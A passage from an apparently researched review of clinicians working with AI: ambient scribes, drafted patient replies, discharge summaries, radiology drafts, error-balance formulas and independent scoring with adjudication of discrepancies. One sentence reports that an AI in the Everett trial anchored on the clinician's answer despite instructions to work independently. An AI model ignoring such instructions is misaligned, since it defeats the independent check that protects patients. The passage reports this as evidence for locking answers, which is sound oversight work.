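The clinician can edit the draft herself or tell the AI what to change. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch, by editing a draft, or by giving the AI instructions for revising it. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. After each AI revision, the clinician has to reread the whole draft, including the sentences that were right the first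 time.

After the clinician signs, other people act on the document. A family doctor may adjust a patient's drugs based on a discharge summary, and a patient may follow the advice in a reply without another professional checking it for mistakes.

### Invented content, omissions and borrowed wording

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California. Thirty-one physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

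Omissions were the most common fault and appeared in 18% of the drafts. Invented content, often called hallucination, appeared in 11.5% and was more dangerous. Physicians rated 9 of the 41 inventions as 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. Another 9.3% of drafts included something from the conversation that was irrelevant or in the wrong place. For example, one draft listed an anxiety drug for the patient when only her spouse took it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and a missing discussion of weight loss, similar to the example above.

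Omissions are harder to catch than invented sentences, which a careful reader can at least see and question. To catch an omission, the clinician has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing, and fluent text around the gap makes that harder. People also remember what they have produced better than what they have only read, and AHRQ cautions that clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves.

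Some drafts contain nothing false but commit the clinician to wording or a plan she would not have chosen. A drafted note might state that a new drug caused a rash where she would have written "likely due to". A drafted reply might advise waiting a week when she would have booked an appointment. Because waiting is defensible, she leaves the advice in, which is a form of anchoring. A count of factual errors would not include this advice, though it could affect the patient more than a wrong date would.

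The true error rates in the UC Davis drafts could be higher than the physicians reported. They usually checked a draft about four hours after the visit, from memory rather than against the recording, so they would have missed any omitted detail that they had also forgotten.

### The error balance

Whether co-authoring lowers or raises the number of errors depends on three quantities:

errors reaching the patient = draft errors × share missed + errors the clinician adds

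In an invented example, 6% of drafts are faulty, clinicians miss 40% of the faults, and they add an error of their own to 1% of documents, perhaps by pasting in the wrong dose. If no document has more than one error, 3.4% of signed documents contain an error (0.06 × 0.40 + 0.01). If clinicians who write without AI make errors in 3% of documents, co-authoring leads to slightly more errors for patients, even if it saves time. To match unaided writing, clinicians would have to miss no more than a third of the faults.

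The table shows what happens to 1,000 documents when the quality of the drafts or the care of the reading changes.

| | Faulty drafts | Faults missed | Errors added | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided writing | – | – | – | 30 |
| The example | 60 | 24 (40%) | 10 | 34 |
| Same drafts, more careful reading | 60 | 12 (20%) | 10 | 22 |
| Better drafts, same reading | 30 | 12 (40%) | 10 | 22 |
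| Better drafts, less careful reading | 30 | 24 (80%) | 10 | 34 |

In the bottom row, the software makes half as many errors as in the example, but patients don't benefit because the clinicians miss twice the share of those errors. This is a realistic worry because people tend to monitor a machine less closely when it is seldom wrong. AHRQ lists this tendency among the risks of asking clinicians to review AI output.

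The formula counts all errors as equal, so it is best to apply it separately to serious and trivial ones. It also leaves out time. If each draft saved one minute, the 1,000 documents in the example would save nearly 17 hours but contain 4 extra errors. That could be acceptable if the errors were misspelt names, but very harmful if they were wrong doses.

The share of errors that clinicians miss is the hardest to measure, because in ordinary practice nobody knows how many there were to find. *For the record*, a review of ambient documentation, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original rate. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, because they usually read well, while a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical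 Practice*, another review, cautions against applying evidence from older speech-recognition systems directly to today's AI scribes.

Clinicians also make errors when they write without AI, and that error rate matters just as much. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study with simulated primary care records, clinicians who rated the summaries found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones.

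### Visit notes from recorded conversations

Ambient scribes have the best evidence of the four products, including two randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent on a note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily be due to chance. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that the time per note fell by an estimated 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group, so the net saving was about 23 seconds. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving on the notes they drafted with AI may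 have been larger.

In surveys, the UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event but did not follow patients' health. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the researchers called for longer studies of the quality, costs and experience of care.

The other trial found a bigger saving. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin got access to Abridge's scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week study, with the starting week chosen at random. The trial compared periods with access to periods before it. The clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, far more than those at UCLA did. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on trials in routine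 care, time in notes fell by 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes. When the team removed extreme values, the saving in note time was still about 20 minutes a day, but the saving in work outside working hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant.

In the Wisconsin study, professional coders also judged that the billing diagnoses matched the documentation better in AI-drafted notes than in human ones (6.87 against 5.94 on a 10-point scale). A language model graded 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Using an AI grader makes it practical to grade thousands of notes, but it may miss the same kinds of mistake that the scribe makes. The planned outcomes included patient follow-up within two weeks, which is at most an indirect sign of a patient's health.

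Evidence from outside the trials suggests that scribes save a modest amount of time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with their colleagues at the same five US institutions. The adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that runs from a large decrease (−1.10) to a sizeable increase (0.61).

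Clinicians' sense of burden fell more consistently than the time they spent on documentation. Burnout scores fell by 20% in the Wisconsin trial, although professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. At UCLA, task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale with DAX and by 31.7 points with Nabla, even though DAX saved almost no time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems with no control group, found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Rebecca Mishuris, a co-author of the Rotenstein study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

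One plausible explanation is that writing from memory after a full clinic is more tiring than the time it takes would suggest. The Wisconsin clinicians said in interviews that they felt less stress and could concentrate on the patient. But everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, so those who hoped for relief from paperwork may have been inclined to report it.

AI drafts are not yet as good as clinicians' notes. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, a trade report, describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardised visits. Thirty raters scored the AI notes lower without knowing who had written each note. The AI notes were unedited, so the study is evidence about the first term of the error balance but provides little evidence about notes that a clinician has edited.

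### Replies to patients' messages

Many health systems let patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, and a language model can draft the reply from the message and parts of the medical record. The clinician can use the draft or start with a blank reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

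*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), an early pilot, found that physicians spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The extra reading is unsurprising, because the physician has to read the draft as well as the patient's message, often for an answer she could have typed in a minute.

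Later results are mixed. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, but were concerned that reviewing and editing could cancel the gain. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a 2026 Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts can add to the editing work. These results concern clinicians' time and text, and don't show whether patients were better or worse off.

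Clinicians' option to ignore a draft is a safeguard. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found an average of 0.69 errors per draft across all drafts, but 0.27 in those that clinicians chose to use. Clinicians apparently reject many of the worst drafts. The checker counted faults such as a lack of empathy as well as dangerous mistakes, and it checked the drafts before clinicians edited them, so 0.27 doesn't measure the errors in the replies that patients received.

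Researchers can measure the share of errors that clinicians miss by planting known errors in draft replies and counting how many the clinicians send. An observational pilot cannot measure this directly. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of automation bias among their nine ophthalmologists, but the doctors edited mostly to adapt generic answers to their own hospital's practice and their patients' expectations. A general-purpose model would not know, for example, how soon a particular hospital lets patients wash their hair after cataract surgery, so its reply could be medically correct but wrong for that hospital's patients.

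### Discharge summaries

The next clinician reads a discharge summary to learn what happened in hospital and what to do now. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 AI-generated summaries in German, so the drafts need checking. A third had the wrong age for the patient, though ordinary software would calculate it correctly. The treatment section was also less than half as long as in physicians' summaries (886 characters against 2,047), which could mean that the AI was concise or that it left things out.

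*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of the whole process at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch with matching templates. The AI filled in the templates with facts from the record, a more constrained task than free writing.

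Summaries took 59 seconds less with the AI (95% confidence interval from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more), and referral letters took 53 seconds more (from 7 seconds less to 113 seconds more). Neither difference was statistically significant. The letters took less than three minutes to write without AI, which left little time to save. Takayama and colleagues also suggest that physicians spent time rewording the AI's rigid drafts because letters vary more in style than summaries.

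Ophthalmologists who did not know the source of each document then graded it from 0 to 10:

| Document | Physician alone | AI draft, edited | AI draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The edited drafts scored higher than what either the physicians or the AI wrote alone, which would be complementarity if the grades reflected what patients need. For summaries, the lead over unaided writing in the main analysis could be due to chance. A single expert graded each case, the hospital department had helped develop the software, and the patients were invented, so there was no patient outcome to measure. The trial graded documents for invented content and potential harm but did not report what share of the draft errors the physicians missed.

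Studies that use real patients' records often leave the same gap. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* compared documents for 101 cases but did not assess readmissions, whether patients took their medicines, or how much time and editing the drafts required.

### Radiology reports

A radiologist editing a draft report has an advantage over a doctor editing a visit note, because the image is still there to check. But the draft report also contains more of the clinical judgement than a visit note does. If it leaves out a nodule, that is a missed diagnosis, and a radiologist who uses the text as a guide may not search that part of the lung. She could reduce this risk by looking at the image before she opens the draft, though she would then save less time.

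Hospitals already have a human version of this arrangement, in which a trainee drafts the report and a senior radiologist revises it. *From Revisions to Insights* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) sorts these revisions by how much they matter. A major revision corrects an error that could cause immediate or irreparable harm, such as a missed collapsed lung. A minor revision may affect treatment, an addition supplies detail, and a stylistic revision changes only the phrasing. The paper also separates findings the trainee missed from findings the trainee saw but misinterpreted.

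Researchers could use the same categories to sort the changes radiologists make to AI drafts, though the sorting takes judgement. Lyo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and three radiologists compare 50 pairs of synthetic draft and final reports. The model found more differences than the radiologists did (an average of 2.98 per pair against 2.43), partly because it could count one missed stroke as several changes. The radiologists agreed only modestly on how serious the differences were (kappa 0.35). Because the reports were synthetic, the test doesn't measure how often radiologists correct a faulty draft.

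Takayama and colleagues note that AI output has matched human writing for relatively short texts such as radiology reports. However, *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that a well-known result of this kind, by Van Veen and colleagues, came from tests of summarising. Summarising findings that someone has already written down is a different task from finding them on a scan. A controlled study of drafts made from images could not use the radiologist's signed report as its reference standard, because if the draft and the radiologist both missed a nodule, the draft would be scored as correct.

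### What edits show

Hospitals can easily count edits, because the software stores both the draft and the final text. At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor measured editing by dividing the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

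A draft may be lightly edited because it was good or because nobody read it properly. Suppose 14.9% of all 7,545 notes in the pilot went out unedited and 5.3% of drafts had a serious error. If physicians left drafts unedited only after reading them carefully, few or none of the unedited notes would contain a serious error. If they left drafts unedited regardless of content, about 60 of those notes would contain one. The share of unedited notes would be 14.9% in both cases.

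The number of words a clinician changes is also a poor guide to how much the edit matters. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" changes only one word but could save a life, while a physician who dislikes the AI's style can rewrite half a page without changing a fact. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* calls edit distance, the usual measure of how much text has changed, superficial.

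*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine and sorted 713 passages that the clinicians had changed. Of these, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. A typical correction changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg". Clinicians changed how certain the text sounded in only 4.1% of the passages. The AI scribes may usually get the certainty right, or clinicians may accept wording that is a little too confident. The study included only notes with edits, so it can't show what clinicians overlooked.

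Edits are better evidence of a draft's quality when the editors have a clear reason to read closely. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a set quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. The paper concludes that the AI's accounts were better. That inference is fair for problems the editors could see, but weaker for omissions, which they could find only by checking the record.

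### Weighing time against errors

The case for co-authoring is strongest where unaided writing works badly. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that ordinary discharge reports are often late or incomplete, which can affect medication safety and follow-up. A decent summary that reaches the family doctor before the patient's next appointment may do more good than a perfect one that arrives a week later. The error balance counts faults in finished documents, so it doesn't measure the benefit of an earlier summary.

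Drafts can also let the clinician pay more attention to the patient during the visit. In the simulated primary care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one, although the encounters were not significantly shorter overall. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin said clinicians were more attentive and notes were easier to read. Only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

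At some hospitals, the alternative to an AI draft is a human scribe's draft. UW Health has cut the number of clinicians who use remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reports that costs have fallen by $4.4 million. The relevant baseline there is the error rate of notes that a scribe drafts and a clinician edits, which may differ from that of notes the clinician writes alone.

The main argument against co-authoring is that the more carefully clinicians check drafts, the less time they save. *For the record* reports that editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulation, and a clinician can always finish sooner by reading less. If a hospital uses the time saved to book more patients, clinicians lose the time they need to read carefully. The clinician saves time immediately, but a symptom omitted from the note may harm the patient months later, when nobody connects the harm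 with the note.

Hospitals can partly guard against this by tracking how many notes clinicians leave unedited or edit heavily, as Taylor and colleagues recommend. A change in either could be an early sign that clinicians are reading less carefully. A stricter check would compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, which would also reveal omitted details that the clinician had forgotten. The checks would have to continue after a successful trial because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, the vendor can change a scribe without notice, and the version in week 15 may not work like the one in week 2.

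## Independent scoring: how answers are kept separate and when a difference counts as a discrepancy

In advice-taking and co-authoring, one clinician handles disagreements with the AI, and she may not notice some of them. Adjudication starts with independent scoring, in which the clinician and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's. Software can then list every case where the answers differ.

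### The procedure

For the 61-year-old man's chest X-ray, the steps would be:

1. The radiologist and the AI get the same evidence, such as the image, the reason for the request and any earlier X-rays.
2. Each records an answer, and the system locks both before it shows either to anyone.
3. Software compares the answers by a rule that the hospital wrote in advance.
4. If the answers agree, the radiologist's answer stands and nobody reviews the case.
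5. If the answers differ enough to count as a discrepancy, the case goes to joint review.
6. Someone checks a random sample of the agreed cases, because the comparison can't detect an error that both made.

In practice, the AI and the clinician often don't have the same evidence. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the past screens of 115,973 women at five UK services. The AI assessed only the four images from the current visit, while human readers could often compare them with earlier mammograms. At women's first screens, where nobody had earlier images, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader recalled 11.8%. At later screens, the AI had the higher recall rate. Some of its extra recalls may have been for marks that a reader could see had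 not changed in years.

A clinician who has examined the patient knows things that are not in the record, and this makes her less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Hospitals shouldn't withhold that knowledge from her just to give her and the AI exactly the same evidence. They can instead give the AI all the information she has that software can read, and tell the reviewer what information the AI lacked.

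Some cases never get an AI answer. In the GEMINI study, the AI excluded about a tenth of mammograms because they fell outside its intended use, so a service that replaces a human reader with AI still needs a human to read those.

### Why the answers have to be locked

The best evidence for locking comes from pairs of human readers. In English breast screening, the computer system can hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare second readers who could see the first opinion with those who could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the opinion was hidden and in 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the opinion made almost no difference.

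When a second reader goes along with a first reader's recall, there is no disagreement to send the case to arbitration. First readers recalled 39,407 women in the group where second readers could see their opinions. If influence explains the whole gap, about 2,200 of those women missed an arbitration they would otherwise have had. But the study was observational, and differences between centres may explain part of the gap. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier opinion to see. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK systems let second readers unblind themselves and that European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

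The clinician and the AI must each answer without access to the other's answer. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at two London services, its result was ready a median of 18 minutes after the screen, and the first human read came about two days later. The system would have to hide the AI's answer until that read was done. It must also keep the clinician's answer from the AI, because the AI in the Everett trial often anchored on that answer despite instructions to work independently.

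### Rules for different kinds of answer

For yes-or-no findings, the simplest rule is to count any difference as a discrepancy. A hospital may instead review differences in one direction only, as GEMINI did with recalls that only the AI suggested. Reviewing only those recalls can find extra cancers but can't remove false alarms.

Some services also review cases that both readers want to recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI in past screens from two London centres. At the centre that arbitrated only when the readers disagreed about a recall, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%). At the other, which arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%). The AI added less work at the second centre because many of the cases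 it flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway.

A yes-or-no rule can also miss a disagreement about location. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, show cases where the AI marked something harmless in the right breast and missed a cancer in the left. If a radiologist had recalled one of these women because of the left breast, a rule comparing only recall decisions would have counted this as agreement. In the Kelly study, the AI flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of these cases but the exact lesion in only 58.1%. A rule that compares each breast separately would catch many location errors without requiring the marks to overlap exactly.

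For ordered grades, the size of a difference doesn't always show whether it would change the patient's care. Suppose an eye disease has grades from 0 to 4 and patients see a specialist from grade 2 upwards. A clinician's 3 and an AI's 4 both lead to a referral, but a 1 and a 2, which are also one grade apart, lead to different decisions. The rule could flag any pair of grades on opposite sides of the referral line, plus any pair at least two grades apart, since a gap that large suggests that the clinician or the AI has missed something.

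Probabilities need the same treatment, because two people who estimate a risk to the nearest percentage point will seldom agree exactly. For example, a hospital might scan patients whose risk of a blood clot in the lung is at least 15%. Estimates of 20% and 60% both lead to a scan, but estimates of 12% and 18% lead to different decisions. If the hospital looked only at the distance between estimates, it would review the first pair and ignore the second. The AI's number also has to be a probability, and many scores are not. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI's score was not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease, so a score of 70 out of 100 can't be compared directly with a clinician's estimate of 70%.

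Free-text diagnoses are the hardest to compare, because the same disease has many names. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, converted each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives synonyms the same code. Their software first tidied the spelling and looked for an exact match, which it found for 84% of physicians' diagnoses and 78% of those from language models. A second program gave each remaining diagnosis the code closest in meaning. On diagnoses that already had an exact match, this program chose the same code 99.4% of the time, though those without one were probably harder to code.

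The hospital then has to decide how closely two ranked lists must agree. In the Zöller study, an individual physician and a language model put the correct diagnosis at different ranks, or only one of them listed it, in 46% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. A rule that required identical lists would therefore send at least that many cases to review. The hospital could instead check whether each party's first diagnosis appears anywhere on the other's list. It could also compare what the clinician and the AI would do next, since "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" may lead to the same antibiotic.

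### Rules that flag too much

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used commercial software to compare 25,104 chest X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed. One algorithm looked for abnormalities in the image, another extracted the findings from the report, and the software flagged the X-ray if an important finding detected in the image was missing from the report. It flagged 5,289 X-rays (21.1%). A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed these and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47, or one for every 151 X-rays reviewed.

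Some of the false discrepancies came from unspecific wording in the reports. A radiologist who writes "known extensive disease" has seen the abnormalities but not listed them, so the software treats them as missed. In a random sample of flagged reports, 17.8% contained wording like this. A form with a box for each finding would avoid the problem, but filling it in would take the radiologist longer than writing a familiar phrase.

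The reviews took about 3 seconds each and less than 5 hours in total. A radiologist can dismiss an obvious false alarm that quickly, but one who dismisses more than 99 of every 100 flags may start to expect false alarms and reject a real finding too. Topff and colleagues had no independent check on the cases the vendor's radiologist rejected, so more than 35 findings could have been missed.

They contrast their result with a study by Cavallo and colleagues, in which similar software looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended 34 of those reports. The result was better partly because CT shows nodules more clearly than X-rays do, but searching for only one kind of finding and ignoring the smallest nodules probably also helped.

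Narrowing the rule for what counts as a discrepancy can't make an AI useful if it is usually wrong when it disagrees. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports for 650 CT scans. They counted any difference in the number, size, type or location of nodules, and found at least one in 546 scans. A senior radiologist reviewed all 546 and upheld the original report in all but two.

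Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues also separated differences that could change the patient's care from those that could not. Limiting review to the first group would still have meant reviewing 340 of the 650 scans. That number may be too high, because two of their examples of missed "actionable" nodules measured 2 mm and 4 mm, below the 6 mm they give as a guide. Even so, if the AI is right in only two of 546 discrepancies, joint review can hardly improve on the radiologist alone.

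The radiologists could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports, so this was not a test of independent scoring. They may have already considered and rejected many of the AI's findings, and copied some of its errors. The reviewer could also see the original report, and there was no biopsy or follow-up to show whether he was right to uphold it.

### Accuracy and workload

The invented example shows what adjudication could gain. With independent errors, the clinician (right in 80% of cases) and the AI (85%) are both right in 68% and disagree in 29%. If the reviewer is right in 80% of those discrepancies, then:

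final accuracy = share in which both are right + discrepancies × share the reviewer gets right

= 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 91.2%

One clinician reads every case and a second reads those with a discrepancy, so the average is 1.29 human reads per case. The usual alternative without AI is a majority vote of clinicians, in which a third reads the case only if the first two disagree. If each clinician is right 80% of the time, the first two agree in 0.80² + 0.20², or 68%, of cases, so the vote averages 2 + 0.32 = 2.32 reads per case. Its accuracy is 89.6%.

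Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive these results in general form. Their "hybrid confirmation tree" accepts the answer if one human and a machine agree, and otherwise follows a second human. If each human is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and all errors are independent, the formulas simplify to:

accuracy of the tree = *h*² + 2*hm*(1 − *h*)

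accuracy of the majority vote = *h*² + 2*h*²(1 − *h*)

The difference is 2*h*(1 − *h*)(*m* − *h*), so the tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a human. In the example, the difference is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

To do better than the AI alone, reviewers still have to be right in more than 58.6% of the discrepancies. If the clinicians' accuracy stayed at 80% while the AI improved, the tree would do worse than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy passed 94.1%, because the reviewer would then reverse more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones.

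Counting reads can understate the reader time that review takes, because a reviewer usually takes longer than the first reader. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single read. The example then needs the equivalent of 1 + 0.29 × 5 = 2.45 reads per case, and the majority vote needs 3.6. Kelly and colleagues use the same weight. In their simulation, AI as second reader cut the reads before arbitration by 46.4% but raised arbitration reads by 60.3%, so total reader time fell by 32.1%.

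These savings depend on having a second reader to replace. A hospital where one radiologist reads each chest X-ray would go from 1 read per X-ray to the equivalent of 2.45. It would spend more time reading in order to improve accuracy, whereas a breast screening service might improve accuracy and save time.

### When errors overlap

If the clinician and the AI often make the same mistakes, there are fewer discrepancies and the reviewer can correct fewer errors. In the table, the clinician stays at 80%, the AI at 85% and the reviewer at 80%, and only the share of cases in which the clinician and the AI are both wrong changes.

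| Both wrong | Discrepancies | Final accuracy | Share reviewers must get right to beat the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | 91.2% | more than 58.6% |
| 8% | 19% | 88.2% | more than 63.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 87.0% | more than 66.7% |
| 15% | 5% | 84.0% | impossible |

In the bottom row, the clinician is wrong every time the AI is, so the reviewer can never improve on the AI's answer. This row has the fewest discrepancies, so a manager who looked only at workload would prefer it. A low discrepancy rate can mean that the clinician and the AI are both accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

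A reviewer who is right in 80% of all cases may be right in a smaller share of the discrepancies, because these are harder than average for clinicians. In the example, the first clinician is wrong in 17 of every 29 discrepancies, and a reviewer with similar training may be wrong in the same cases.

Berger and colleagues model this overlap by assuming that the second person repeats the first person's result, right or wrong, in a certain share of cases and answers independently in the rest. If that share is 30% for the two clinicians, the reviewer is right in 86% of the cases the first clinician got right but only 56% of those the first clinician got wrong. The reviewer then settles 68% of the discrepancies correctly instead of 80%, and final accuracy falls from 91.2% to 87.8%. If the clinician and the AI are also both wrong in 8% of cases, final accuracy drops further, to 85.7%, barely above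 that of the AI alone.

The majority vote loses more accuracy with the same 30% overlap, dropping from 89.6% to 84.7%, because all three voters are clinicians. Replacing one clinician with an AI is most useful where clinicians tend to make the same mistakes and the AI makes different ones.

### The hybrid confirmation tree on real decisions

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by reanalysing six existing datasets in which people and a machine had answered the same questions. Two were sets of 100 skin images, 20 of them showing melanomas, that about 150 dermatologists had classified. Of the others, one covered deepfake videos, one covered predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and two covered geopolitical forecasts. For each case, the team formed every ordered pair of people, put the machine between them and applied the rule.

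The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in all six datasets, with gains from 2.3 points for rearrest to 10.4 points for skin images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human choices. The team had picked the operating point that gave the tree its best accuracy, which could have exaggerated its advantage, but the differences remained when they chose the point on one part of the data and tested it on another.

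The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, largely because people's errors were related to the machine's and, in five of the six datasets, even more closely related to other people's. Berger and colleagues still favour the tree because a human approves each decision, which matters for accountability and may help when the machine fails unexpectedly. This is reasonable, but the tree was less accurate on average, and these datasets can't show how many serious failures a human would prevent.

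The tree also lets a service trade missed illness against false alarms by changing the machine's operating point. If the point is so low that the machine calls every case positive, one positive answer from either human is enough. If it is so high that the machine calls every case negative, both humans must answer positive. With two clinicians who each have 80% sensitivity and specificity and make independent errors, the low setting detects 96% of ill patients and wrongly flags 36% of healthy ones, while the high setting detects 64% and wrongly flags 4%. Settings in between give intermediate results, so a cancer service could accept more false alarms than a service whose next step is risky surgery.

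The skin results are the most relevant to medicine, but they come from images that dermatologists classified for research. The reanalysis also differs from joint review because its second human answered without knowing that there was a disagreement or what the other answers were. A reviewer in joint review knows both, which could make her better or worse at settling the case than this simulated tie-breaker.

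### Combining lists of diagnoses

Open-ended diagnosis has an advantage for independent scoring because two physicians who both miss a diagnosis will often name different diseases, so comparing their answers can reveal some cases in which both are wrong. This can't happen with a yes-or-no finding, where two mistaken readers always agree.

Zöller and colleagues found this pattern in 2,133 written cases from an online platform, with 40,762 answers from physicians and up to five ranked diagnoses from each of five language models. A physician and a model were less likely to put the same diagnosis first when both were wrong than they were overall. Depending on the model, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where the model had left it out, usually in first place. The models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases where the physician had left it out.

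The team merged the lists with a formula instead of sending disagreements to a reviewer. A diagnosis scored 1 if it was first on a list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The team multiplied each score by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases, then added up the scores for each diagnosis. The diagnosis with the highest total went first on the merged list. One physician and one model did better together than either did alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

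The formula avoids the workload of joint review because it needs no reviewer, but it can't re-examine the patient. Zöller and colleagues suggest that a hybrid confirmation tree could call in another physician only when the first physician and the models disagree. They tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians would have less to add unless they seldom miss the diagnoses that newer models still miss. The cases were also chosen partly for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound for ordinary practice.

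### When the operating point drifts

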